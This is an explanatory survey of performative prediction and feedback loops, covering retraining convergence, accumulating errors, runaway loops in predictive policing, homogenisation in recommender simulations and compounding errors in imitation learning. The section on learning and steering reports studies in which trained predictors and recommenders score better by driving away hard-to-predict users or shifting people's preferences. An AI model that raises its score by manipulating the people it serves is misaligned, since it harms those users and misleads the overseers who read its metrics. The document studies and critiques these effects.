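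Developers can check fairly easily whether a predictor is stable by collecting data while it is in use and refitting it to see whether it changes. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain that optimality is much harder to confirm because developers would have to know how every alternative would perform on the data it would itself produce, and they see only the data from predictors they have deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because nothing in the data contradicts the predictor, even if a much better one exists.

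A stable point can be very bad. ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical* describes a retailer that sets prices from past demand. Suppose it sells 100 − 10p items a month at a price of £p. Revenue is highest at £5, when it sells 50 items for a total of £250. But if the retailer treats last month's demand as fixed, it will conclude that a higher price would bring in more money. If it raises the price a little each month, in proportion to sales, it will approach £10, where it sells nothing. That price is stable because the retailer has no reason, based on its data, to change it.

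### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the parameters move by one unit. The earth mover's distance measures this movement as the smallest average distance the records must shift to turn one distribution into the other. The strong convexity, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a larger γ means the loss rises more sharply as the parameters move away from the best fit. The smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a record changes.

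The condition works because it makes each round of retraining bring any two predictors closer together. If their parameters are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the two average losses differ by at most βεd. Since the loss has a curvature of at least γ, this difference can move the best fit by at most βεd/γ. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the predictors by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, predictors from all starting points approach the same stable point. With a ratio of one half, ten rounds reduce the distance by a factor of more than 1,000.

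The condition is sufficient for convergence, but retraining may also converge in some cases that violate it. Perdomo and colleagues show that if any one of the requirements is dropped, there are problems in which retraining never converges. For example, if the loss is a straight line instead of a curve, the best fit is always at one end of the permitted range. Even very weak feedback can then make the predictor switch ends every round.

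Weak feedback also keeps the stable point close to the optimum. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a record changes. In the coin example the distance is 0.028. Finding the optimum directly is difficult because the performative risk can be non-convex even when the loss is convex. A search that improves the predictor step by step may therefore stop at a point that isn't the optimum.

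These results assume unlimited data in each round. With finite samples, the predictor ends up near the stable point and keeps moving around it. The guarantee from Perdomo and colleagues requires a number of records that grows exponentially with the number of variables, which is impractical for a predictor with hundreds of features. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a later result that needs far less data per round. The predictor can adjust slightly after every record, and its expected squared distance from the stable point still roughly halves each time the number of updates doubles. Deploying after each update works well when feedback is weak, but when feedback is stronger, the predictor can converge faster if developers collect more data before each deployment.

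According to ICLR Blogposts, the assumptions are still strict enough to rule out many of the problems that motivated the theory and make its methods difficult to apply. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters, so the theorem doesn't apply to the networks that video sites use. Companies also rarely know how sensitive their users' behaviour is to changes in the predictor, and they can't calculate this from the records of a single predictor.

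### How a small error accumulates

Retraining can converge and still accumulate a large error. Suppose a fault in a video site's logging software adds one second to every recorded watch time. Without feedback, the forecasts would be one second too high while the fault lasted. But if the forecasts influence how prominently the site displays its videos, the inflated forecasts also change how long people watch.

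If each round adds an error c and passes on a share b of the last prediction, the error e in the forecasts follows

e_(t+1) = c + b · e_t

Starting from zero, the error after t rounds is

e_t = c(1 + b + b² + … + b^(t−1)) = c(1 − b^t)/(1 − b)

When b is between −1 and 1, the term b^t shrinks towards zero and the error tends to c/(1 − b). For c = 1, this gives the following errors.

| Feedback strength b | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | Limit |
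|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.94 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.10 | 8.78 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 1.1 | 1 | 6.11 | 57.3 | none |

A one-second error grows to two seconds at b = 0.5 and ten at b = 0.9. At b = 1 the error grows by a second every round, and above 1 it grows by more each round. Mildly self-defeating predictions, with b between −1 and 0, reduce the error. If b is below −1, each correction overshoots by more than the last.

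Strong feedback also makes the error slower to approach its limit. The error passes 90% of its limit after four rounds at b = 0.5 and after 22 rounds at b = 0.9. With b = 0.9, a company that retrained daily and tested the predictor for a week would see an error of about five seconds, half its eventual size.

An audit could miss most of the problem. At b = 0.9 the fault eventually raises the forecasts by ten seconds, but the more prominent display also raises actual watch times by nine. An auditor with a stopwatch would find the forecasts only one second too high, and an auditor who relied on the faulty log would find no error. Timing viewers would reveal more of the error if the feedback didn't involve them. For example, if the site filled gaps in its training data with old forecasts, the error could build up in the same way while watch times stayed the same, and the forecasts would be ten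 seconds too high.

### Strong feedback

Perdomo and colleagues' condition requires feedback to be weak relative to the curvature of the loss, which may not be true on a site where the ranking largely determines what people watch. Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that a modified form of retraining can converge however strong the feedback is, as long as some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the predictor.

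He calls this part the stable signal. In his example it is the quality of a video, and the feedback comes from the site displaying videos with high forecasts more prominently. If s(x) is the stable signal for video x and f_t(x) is the current forecast, the average watch time is s(x) + b · f_t(x). Hardt then adds a penalty to the squared error, δ · f(x)², which makes large forecasts costly. Developers commonly use such penalties, known as regularisation, to stop a predictor from fitting accidents in its training data. Here the penalty weakens the feedback. Because the forecast that minimises the penalised error is the average watch time divided by 1 + δ, retraining gives

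f_(t+1)(x) = (s(x) + b · f_t(x)) / (1 + δ)

Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by b/(1 + δ), so retraining converges if b is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. The forecasts approach

s(x) / (1 + δ − b)

Developers can therefore make retraining converge under any positive feedback by choosing δ larger than b − 1. All the forecasts end up as the same multiple of the stable signal, so they put the videos in the same order as the signal does. Hardt describes this as retraining converging to the direction of the signal.

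Suppose videos A and B have stable signals of 6 and 3 seconds and b is 1.5. Without a penalty, the forecasts would grow without limit. With a penalty of δ = 1, they approach 12 seconds for A and 6 for B. Even if the first predictor forecast 4 seconds for A and 20 for B, the ranking would be correct from the fifth retraining on.

The forecast watch times are still wrong. When the site forecasts 12 seconds for A, people actually watch for 6 + 1.5 × 12 = 24. The developers could double the forecast to match, but ranking videos by the doubled forecasts would change the watch time again, to 42 seconds. A video site may only need the ranking, but a lender that sets interest rates needs an accurate probability of default. Hardt gives a formula that uses an estimate of b from successive predictors to convert the forecasts to the stable point of ordinary retraining, but that point isn't always meaningful.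 For video A it would be 6/(1 − 1.5), or −12 seconds, and at b = 1 it doesn't exist.

If only the ranking matters, developers can instead rescale all the forecasts to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that this also recovers the direction of the signal under any positive feedback that is equally strong for all videos, unless the first predictor points in exactly the opposite direction. Recovery takes longer when feedback is stronger relative to the signal.

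The ranking can be wrong when feedback is stronger for some videos than for others. Suppose b is 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B, perhaps because B's audience watches whatever comes first. With δ = 1, the forecasts converge to 4 seconds for A and 6 for B, although A's stable signal is twice B's. Hardt allows for such differences in his equations and acknowledges that the result may no longer point in the direction of the signal.

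The stable signal also isn't necessarily quality. It includes the effect of everything that the predictor doesn't influence, such as a misleading thumbnail or viewers' prejudice against a presenter. It would also include a logging fault that adds more time to some videos than to others, and retraining would preserve that error in the ranking.

Hardt's proof covers responses that are linear in the forecast, and some curved ones if the developers choose a matching loss. The main results assume that the data are unlimited and continue to include every kind of video. A site that never displays its lowest-ranked videos violates the second assumption. Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on generated text, with fresh human writing as the stable signal.

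### Feedback combined with outside change

The stable signal may itself change, as viewers' interests do with the seasons and the news. Lee and Zrnic's mixture of self-caused and outside change can be written as

D_t(θ) = (1 − a_t) · D(θ) + a_t · P_t

Here P_t is the part of the data in round t that the predictor doesn't affect, and a_t is its share. Lee and Zrnic prove that a round of retraining multiplies the distance to that round's stable point by at most (1 − a_t)εβ/γ, so a larger share of outside data weakens the feedback. If εβ/γ is 1.5, Perdomo and colleagues' theorem doesn't guarantee convergence. But if half the data come from outside, Lee and Zrnic's bound is 0.75, and each round moves the predictor closer to that round's stable point.

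However, the stable point now moves as well. If it moves by a distance d each round and retraining multiplies the remaining distance by r, the predictor can stay up to d/(1 − r) behind. This is the formula for the accumulating error, with d in place of c. At r = 0.75, the predictor can stay up to four units behind a stable point that moves one unit per round.

Lee and Zrnic measure performance by regret, the total extra loss compared with deploying each round's stable point. Their upper bound on regret grows with the total distance the stable points move. Retraining is therefore easier when outside data hardly change. When those data fluctuate rapidly, a predictor retrained on the latest round may fit conditions that no longer hold. A predictor with low regret may still perform poorly, because the stable points it is compared with may perform poorly too.

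### Learning and steering

When predictions influence behaviour, a predictor can achieve a low error either by fitting people's behaviour better or by making their behaviour easier to fit. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering. They separate the two by comparing a new predictor θ with the current one, φ:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average loss of the new predictor, θ, on data produced under the current predictor, φ. The term in square brackets is the change in the new predictor's loss when the data respond to it. Learning means reducing the first term, and steering means making the bracketed term negative.

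In the coin example, the optimal predictor improves on the stable one entirely by steering. On the existing data, its error is slightly higher, 0.2014 compared with 0.2006. Deploying it makes the coin more lopsided, which lowers its error to 0.2000. Ordinary retraining would never switch to the optimal predictor, because it evaluates each candidate on existing data.

Other training methods can favour steering without anyone intending it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a predictor of clicks whose developers judge it by accuracy. If it is right about 90% of clicks for half its users and 60% for the other half, who are equally active, its overall accuracy is 75%. If the less predictable users leave, accuracy rises to 90% although the predictions are no better. Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive to drive users away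 is present whenever doing so would improve the score, and that it is hidden if the training method can't respond to that effect.

Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple task, forecasting two random numbers that averaged zero. The best forecast was zero for both. But if a predictor forecast more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became easier to predict in the next round. Predictors trained in the standard way almost never made forecasts that high. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many predictors side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Predictors that made the next round easier could now score well and be copied, and with large populations the forecasts often rose above 0.5.

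Training a system only for its immediate score is a common way to hide the incentive, but it didn't always work. In another test, one action lost half a point immediately and earned a full point in the next round. Q-learning, set to ignore future rewards, should have avoided that action, but in three of five runs it kept choosing the action 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its previous action, it credited the current choice with points that the previous one had earned.

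Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site on which readers became more interested in whatever topic appeared at the top, and used the site less if the top article didn't interest them. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than standard training, but it also changed readers' interests more and changed the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of reader was left. The researchers had designed the simulation to produce some shift, and they tested whether the training method could increase it. It did so only among predictors with an accuracy above 60%.

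Steering is more direct when developers train a recommender to maximise engagement over a long period. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose preferences gradually adapted to what the recommender offered. Users with certain preferences chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The paper compared a recommender that maximised engagement at each step with one that maximised it over the long term. It scored users' choices by their preferences at the time, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

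| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by original preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender achieved the most engagement by moving users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Judged by users' original preferences, their eventual choices had slightly negative value. The short-term recommender moved users in the same direction, but less. When Carroll and colleagues added the other two scores to the training objective, the long-term recommender kept users much closer to their original preferences but lost about 30% of its engagement.

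They designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would gain by shifting preferences, and they caution that this may not be true of every real service. Real users' preferences may also change in more complicated ways than those of the simulated users. They wrote in the 2022 paper that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative or otherwise unwanted influence recommenders have on people's preferences in practice.

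## Simulations in which the predictor decides what gets recorded

Hardt's proof that retraining recovers the order of the stable signal assumes that the data continue to include every kind of case. Selective recording violates this assumption. For example, police discover crime mostly where they patrol. If they predict crime from their records and use the predictions to decide where to patrol, the predictor determines where the next records come from, and the records can drift away from the true crime rates.

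### Patrols that follow recorded crime

Suppose crime is 1.2 times as common in district A as in district B, and patrols discover crime in proportion to both the true rate and the number of officers present. The police first split their patrols evenly between the districts, then divide them each month in the same ratio as the previous month's discoveries.

| Months | Patrols in A for each patrol in B | A's share of patrols |
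|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 55% |
| 2 | 1.44 | 59% |
| 5 | 2.49 | 71% |
| 10 | 6.19 | 86% |
| 20 | 38.3 | 97% |

A has 1.2/2.2 of the crime, or about 55%, so the split is correct after one month. But A then has 1.2 times as many patrols, and each of them discovers 1.2 times as much crime, so the next ratio is 1.44. The force counts the same difference in crime again every month. The logarithm of the ratio grows by log 1.2 each month, which is the formula for accumulating error with b = 1, so the ratio grows without limit.

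Few forces would discard everything except last month's records, and keeping older data slows the drift. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyse a force that keeps every record for ever. They model its records as an urn with a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each crime recorded in B. Every day goes as follows:

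1. The force draws a ball at random, sends its one officer to the district of that colour, and puts the ball back.
2. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to that district's crime rate.
3. If the officer discovers one, the force adds another ball of the same colour.

The share of red balls is both the predictor's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer will go to A tomorrow.

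If the two districts have equal crime rates, the share of red balls eventually settles, but usually not at one half. If the urn starts with n_A red and n_B black balls, the final share is a random draw from the beta distribution with parameters n_A and n_B, with mean n_A/(n_A + n_B). With one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With 600 red and 400 black, the final share will almost certainly be between 55% and 65%. An imbalance in a large stock of old records therefore persists, however long the force keeps collecting data. If the officer instead chose a district by tossing a coin each day, the records would converge to the true, equal rates.

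If the rates differ at all, the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10% and 11%. When the urn holds n_A red and n_B black balls, new balls arrive on average in the ratio

n_A · λ_A : n_B · λ_B

where λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates. This ratio always favours the district with more crime by more than the urn's current contents do, so each day's additions tend to push the urn further in that direction.

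This can take a very long time. If both colours start with the same large number of balls, then, ignoring chance, when the black balls have multiplied by a factor k, the red balls have multiplied by k^(λ_A/λ_B). With crime 1.2 times as common in A, the share of red balls passes the correct 55% when the urn holds 2.7 times as many balls as at the start. The share is only 60% when the urn holds ten times as many, and it doesn't reach 86% until the urn holds about 33,000 times as many. The force that used only last month's records reached 86% in ten months. Practical systems usually fall between these two cases, since they gradually discard old data.

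Whether it is a mistake to send all patrols to one district depends on the goal. Ensign and colleagues define success as giving each district a share of the police equal to its share of the crime. In their model, a force that wanted to discover as many crimes as possible would do best to send its officer to the district with the 11% rate every day, because the officer never runs out of crime to find there. But the force would still be wrong to conclude from its records that the other district has almost no crime.

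### Crime that residents report

Police also learn about crime from the public. Ensign and colleagues distinguish discovered crime, which officers observe on patrol, from reported crime, which residents tell the police about. Reports arrive from both districts wherever the officer is, so they aren't part of the loop. In the extended model, discovered crimes have a weight of w_d and reported crimes a weight of w_r, and the weights add up to 1. A's final share of the patrols, x, is then the solution between 0 and 1 of

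Δx² − (Δ + R)x + w_r · λ_A = 0

with Δ = w_d(λ_B − λ_A) and R = w_r(λ_A + λ_B). The table gives the results when crime is 1.2 times as common in A.

| Weight of reported crime | A's final share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 100% | 54.5% |
| 50% | 56.8% |
| 10% | 71.3% |
| 1% | 95.3% |
| 0% | 100% |

Ensign and colleagues conclude that reports weaken the feedback but can't entirely remove its effect. In this example, the remaining error is only about two percentage points when the two sources have equal weight. The loop is a serious problem mainly when residents seldom report an offence or when discovery rates differ greatly between districts.

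These figures depend on residents reporting crime at its true rate in both districts, whatever the police do. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and by type of crime. If people in B are less willing to call the police, a predictor based on reports alone will also send too few officers there, even without feedback.

### Simulations of Oakland

Drug use rarely has a victim who would call the police, so records of it depend heavily on where officers look. Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated using PredPol, a commercial predictor, to direct drug patrols in Oakland, California. According to Ensign and colleagues, Lum and Isaac started from the city's historical crime records and estimated actual drug use with a synthetic population based on public health surveys. When the simulated police added their own discoveries to the data, PredPol's forecasts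 diverged substantially from the estimated true rates and repeatedly sent officers back to the same neighbourhoods.

PredPol treats crimes rather like earthquakes, which are often followed by aftershocks. Its forecast for region r at time t is

λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω · e^(−ω(t − t_i))

Here μ_r is the region's background rate, and the sum runs over past incidents in the region, at times t_i. Each incident raises the forecast by an amount that depends on θ and ω, and this increase fades at the rate ω. The only inputs are the times and places of recorded incidents, so the model cannot distinguish a district with little crime from one with few patrols.

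Ensign and colleagues ran further simulations with Lum and Isaac's data for three parts of the city.

| Region | Recorded incidents | Estimated drug-use incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| Most recorded incidents | 609 | 3.69 |
| Second most | 379 | 2.82 |
| Chosen at random | 7 | 2.36 |

The most heavily recorded region had 87 times as many incidents on file as the third, randomly chosen region, but its estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high. Allocating patrols in proportion to drug use would give the first region 57% of the officers when paired with the second, and 61% when paired with the third.

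In the urn simulation, each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, so old records gradually lost their influence. Over 1,000 simulated days, the first region's share moved towards 100% in both pairings when the data contained only discovered crime. When reported crime was added at equal weight, the shares settled closer to the correct values but were still wrong.

Ensign and colleagues retrained PredPol each day on the previous 180 days of data and sent officers to each region with a probability proportional to its forecast. Over 300 simulated years, the forecasts varied widely from one run to the next and didn't settle at each region's correct share of crime. PredPol still seemed vulnerable to feedback when the data included many reported crimes. The forecasts came much closer to the correct shares when the researchers discarded some of the crimes that officers discovered in the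 region PredPol favoured.

The simulations show that PredPol's estimates can diverge from the true crime rates even when officers record everything accurately. How far this would have happened in Oakland is less certain, because the "true" drug use is itself an estimate. The simulations also keep crime rates fixed, so patrols neither deter crime nor move it to other streets. If real patrols deterred crime, extra officers would discover less of it and the feedback loop would be weaker. Field trials can test whether patrols have this effect.

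### Recommenders and similar users

Recommenders also collect most of their data on items that their own predictions bring to people's attention. Simulations of recommenders have mainly concerned homogenisation, in which people's recorded behaviour becomes more alike. Much of the argument goes back to *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017).

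They simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. Ten new items arrived each round, and each user chose one item that they hadn't chosen before. Users had a good but imperfect idea of how much they would value an item, and they also favoured items near the top of the recommended list. They chose the item with the highest value of

rank^(−0.8) × known value

The item in tenth place had to be worth 6.3 times as much to a user as the top item for the user to choose it.

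Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar other user, by the recommender's estimate, and measured the overlap in their choices with the Jaccard index. This is the number of items both users have chosen divided by the number that at least one of them has chosen. If two people have each chosen ten items and have five in common, their index is 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should often choose the same things, so the researchers subtracted the index that the same pair would have had under an ideal recommender with access to everyone's true preferences.

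With a single round of training, users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference soon faded. With retraining every round, every method except random recommendation made users' choices more alike than the ideal recommender did. The difference kept growing without a matching gain in how much users valued their choices. Users who got less value also tended to overlap more with their partners. Tastes were fixed, so the growing similarity was only in what users chose.

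The retrained version also started with much less data that no recommender had influenced. The recommender that trained once did so after 50 rounds in which users saw only new items in random order, while the retrained one started after ten such rounds. Some of the extra homogenisation may come from this smaller initial dataset rather than from retraining.

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated one user whose interests change in response to recommendations. The simulation ran for 5,000 steps and displayed five of 100 items at each step. The user clicks a displayed item with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), where μ is the user's interest in that item. A click adds a small amount δ to μ, and ignoring the item subtracts δ. The value of δ differs between items and is negative for about half of them, so clicking one of those items makes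 the user less interested in it.

For an item with a positive δ, this rule reinforces whatever interest the user already has. At μ = 1 the chance of a click is 73%, so the interest rises by 0.46δ on average each time the item appears. At μ = −1 it falls by the same amount. Four of the five recommenders soon narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew fastest with clicks; the fifth chose at random. Interests changed fastest under a recommender that had information identifying these items. Among the others, one with access to the user's exact current interests changed them faster than two that had to learn from clicks.

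Adding a little noise to the recommender that knew the user's interests made those interests change faster, because the recommender occasionally displayed an item with a larger δ, which then came to dominate the recommendations. More noise slowed the change. Jiang and colleagues also found that continually adding new items could stop interests from becoming ever more extreme, provided that the recommender kept trying the new items.

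### Simulations with real purchase data

The users in both of those simulations were invented. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) started from the Amazon purchase histories of 2,191 Americans, covering 1,561 product categories such as coffee and vitamins. After six months of real data, they simulated two years of shopping and retrained the recommender every month. The simulated customers shopped on the same days as the real ones and bought the same number of items, but the program determined what they bought.

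For each purchase, the customer picked from the recommender's list of 20 categories with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise the customer chose from a set in which 40% of the categories were popular with everyone, 40% came from the customer's own most frequent purchases, and 20% were random ones the customer had never bought. The researchers ran the simulation at adoption rates from 0 to 1.

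They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if purchases are evenly divided between items and close to 1 if nearly all are of one item among many. A higher coefficient means less diversity. They calculated it for each customer's purchases and for all customers' purchases combined, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose each of four customers buys a different favourite nine times and vitamins once. Their individual coefficients are 0.4 and the collective one is 0.1. If recommendations lead each of them to buy the favourite five times and vitamins five times, the individual coefficients fall to 0, but the collective one rises to 0.3 because vitamins account for half of all sales.

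The simulation produced much the same pattern. At the end of the two years, the average individual coefficient was 11% to 35% lower with full adoption than with none, depending on the recommender, which means individual diversity rose. The collective coefficient was higher for most recommenders, so collective diversity fell in those cases.

Whether customers became more alike depended on the recommender. With full adoption, the average Jaccard index between customers more than doubled under LightGCN, which recommended only the 20 most popular categories. It fell by a third under NeuMF, and collective diversity ended up about where it would have been without recommendations. NeuMF was also the most accurate recommender in the initial test, so greater accuracy doesn't necessarily make customers more alike.

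Four months later, in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), much the same team seemed to reach the opposite conclusion about individuals. They ran a similar simulation on Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening histories. When they compared adoption rates at the end of the two years, individual diversity again tended to be higher with more adoption, clearly for music but only slightly for shopping. They call this apparent increase "illusory" because, when they kept the adoption rate fixed and followed customers over time, individual diversity fell throughout, on both datasets and at every adoption rate.

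The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Suppose the average individual coefficient rises from 0.5 to 0.6 over two years without recommendations, and from 0.4 to 0.5 with full adoption. At the end, customers who follow recommendations have more diverse purchases than those who don't (0.5 against 0.6), but both groups' purchases are less diverse than at the start. The 2025 paper mainly compares the two groups with each other, and the 2026 paper also compares each group with its own starting point.

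The smaller differences between the simulations probably affected the size of the results more than their direction. In 2025 the researchers retrained each recommender on only the most recent months. In 2026 they retrained at first on all earlier data, and later on the last twelve months plus the initial records. The selections of customers and recommenders also differed.

Calling the increase illusory goes too far, because diversity in the 2026 simulation also fell at an adoption rate of zero, where nobody followed a recommendation. The decline therefore can't be due to recommendations alone. Part of it may come from the rule for independent choices, which favours popular items and the customer's own past purchases. Part may also come from the measure, if it counts purchases from the start of each customer's history. For example, someone who buys coffee three times as often as tea might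 have bought each once in the first week, giving a coefficient of 0. After 20 purchases, 15 of coffee and 5 of tea, the coefficient is 0.25, although the person's habits haven't changed. Comparing different adoption rates at the same date gives a better estimate of what the recommender contributes.

The individual coefficient also covers only items the person has bought at least once, so someone who buys only coffee scores 0, the same as someone who buys 50 products equally often. In the music simulation, Barlacchi and colleagues found that one recommender lowered the coefficient mainly by spreading people's listening more evenly over artists they already knew. They caution that this wasn't genuine exploration.

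### How much is due to feedback

A recommender can make people alike without any feedback, by recommending the same few items to everyone. The 2026 simulation shows a sign of this. On the Amazon data, three of the eight recommenders stood out for making customers more alike. In the initial test, before the simulated loop began, each of these three recommended less than 8% of the items, and one recommended under 2%, about 25 of 1,448. The other five each recommended at least 39%. Retraining may have made the concentration worse, but much of it was probably there from the start.

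In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) isolated the effect of feedback more directly by running two copies of the same recommender. One learned from users' ratings of the items it had recommended, as usual, and the other learned from ratings of randomly chosen items. Both recommended the items they predicted users would like, so the main difference was whether the training data depended on past recommendations. They then measured how much different users' recommendations overlapped, relative to the overlap under an ideal recommender.

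They did this in two simulated worlds. In one, they had estimated users' tastes from real film ratings, and feedback increased homogenisation. In the other, a new version of the world that Chaney and colleagues had invented, feedback reduced it. There, the copy trained on random items made users' recommendations more alike than the copy trained on its own selections.

This undermines the usual explanation of Chaney and colleagues' result. They compared each recommender with an ideal one, so their measure included the effects of all the recommender's shortcomings. Krauth and colleagues tested matrix factorisation, which describes each user and item by a short list of numbers. Such a list leaves out some individual tastes, so different people can look alike. Krauth and colleagues conclude that this kind of simplification, and the amount of data, can affect homogenisation more than feedback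 does. However, their test isn't an exact repetition, because they compared the items recommended while Chaney and colleagues compared the items users chose. It also covers only one type of recommender.

### The effect of assumptions about users

All these results depend on rules that the researchers chose for how people respond. In a simpler version of Jiang and colleagues' model, a user's interest in an item is multiplied by 1 + k each time the item appears. If k is 0.1, an interest of 1 grows to 117 after 50 appearances. If k is −0.1, because the user gets bored, it shrinks to 0.005. The same recommender can therefore make an interest much stronger or almost disappear, depending on the value of k, which the simulation can't determine. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't observe interests directly and would need a reliable substitute to study the effect in practice.

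The purchase simulations also make the strong assumption that the adoption rate doesn't depend on how good the recommendations are. With full adoption, customers must buy from one of the 20 recommended categories even if none appeals to them. If a recommender offers everyone the same 20, customers will inevitably become more alike. Real customers might ignore such a list, which would weaken the effect. By contrast, users in Chaney and colleagues' simulations could choose something further down the list if they valued it enough.

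The purchase simulations also fix how much everyone buys, so recommendations can't lead people to shop more often or to leave. In the 2025 paper, Barlacchi and colleagues list price, brand loyalty and the desire for novelty among the influences they left out. They also cite research by Zeng and colleagues in which a different model of how users choose significantly changed the predicted diversity.

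Real purchase histories don't remove this problem, because they provide only a realistic starting point and realistic shopping days. The program still generates every later response to a recommendation. A simulation is more informative about differences between two runs with the same rule, such as Krauth and colleagues' comparison of selected and random training data. Even these differences may change under another rule, as they did between the two worlds in that test. A result that persists under several plausible rules gives better reason to expect the same from real users.

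Researchers can also check simulated results against experiments. Barlacchi and colleagues point out that their 2025 result agrees with a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar on a retail site, where recommendations raised individual diversity and lowered collective diversity. The agreement makes the direction of the effect more credible for shopping, but it doesn't confirm the simulated size or that repeated retraining would make the effect grow.

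## Errors in chained predictions of behaviour

The shoppers and readers in those simulations followed rules that researchers had written. Researchers can instead train a predictor on records of real behaviour and let it generate a simulated person's actions one after another. Developers of self-driving cars fill virtual roads with such simulated drivers and pedestrians, and developers of chatbots test them on simulated customers. Each predicted action becomes part of the input to the next prediction, so one mistake can lead to more. These errors can compound within a single forecast in seconds, without any retraining.

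Suppose a predictor learns to steer from recordings of careful drivers, who stay near the middle of the lane. A small mistake takes the simulated car towards the verge, a position that rarely appears in the recordings. This covariate shift, caused by the predictor's own output, makes the next prediction less reliable, which may take the car further out.

An open-loop test does not measure how errors build up over a chain of predictions, because it supplies the true history before each prediction. In a closed-loop test, the predictor has to continue from its own output.

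### The cost of a first mistake

Imitation learning trains a predictor to act as a person does, using recordings of the person's behaviour. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, fits the predictor to pairs of situations and actions as if the pairs were unrelated. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the predictor's extra loss compared with the person's can grow with the square of the number of steps.

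Let ε be the probability of a wrong action in situations that real people reached, and let T be the number of steps. If mistakes have no consequences, the expected number is εT. In a worse case, the first mistake leaves the predictor lost, and every later step is wrong too. A first mistake at step t has probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and spoils T − t + 1 steps. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, add these up to get the expected number of wrong steps:

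εT + ε(1 − ε)(T − 1) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(T−1)

When εT is small, this is about εT²/2. The table uses an error rate of 0.1%.

| Steps | Mistakes have no consequences | First mistake spoils every later step | General bound, εT² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

For 100 steps, the general bound is about twice the middle case because ε is only an average over the steps. A predictor with an average error rate of 0.1% could be wrong 10% of the time at the first step and never at the other 99. If that first mistake spoils the whole sequence, the expected number of wrong steps is 0.1 × 100 = 10.

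In every row of the table, the predictor would be 99.9% accurate in an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test of 1,000 steps, it could be wrong on more than a third of them. The number of errors in a real chain depends on whether the predictor can recover from a mistake.

### Corrections in the situations the predictor reaches

More recordings of careful drivers would add few examples of recovery. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects those examples directly:

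1. The developers train a predictor on an expert's recorded behaviour.
2. They let the predictor act and record the situations it reaches.
3. The expert states the right action for each of those situations.
4. The developers add these answers to all the earlier data, train the predictor again, and return to step 2.

The predictor influences which situations enter the data, but the expert supplies the answers, so its mistakes don't become examples to copy.

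Suppose a predictor has an error rate of ε in the situations that its own predictions lead to. Let u be the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost over a sequence of T steps is at most uTε, which grows linearly with T as long as u doesn't increase with T. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 0.1 if u is 1 and 0.5 if u is 5. If a mistake is impossible to recover from, u can be as large as 100, which makes the bound 10.

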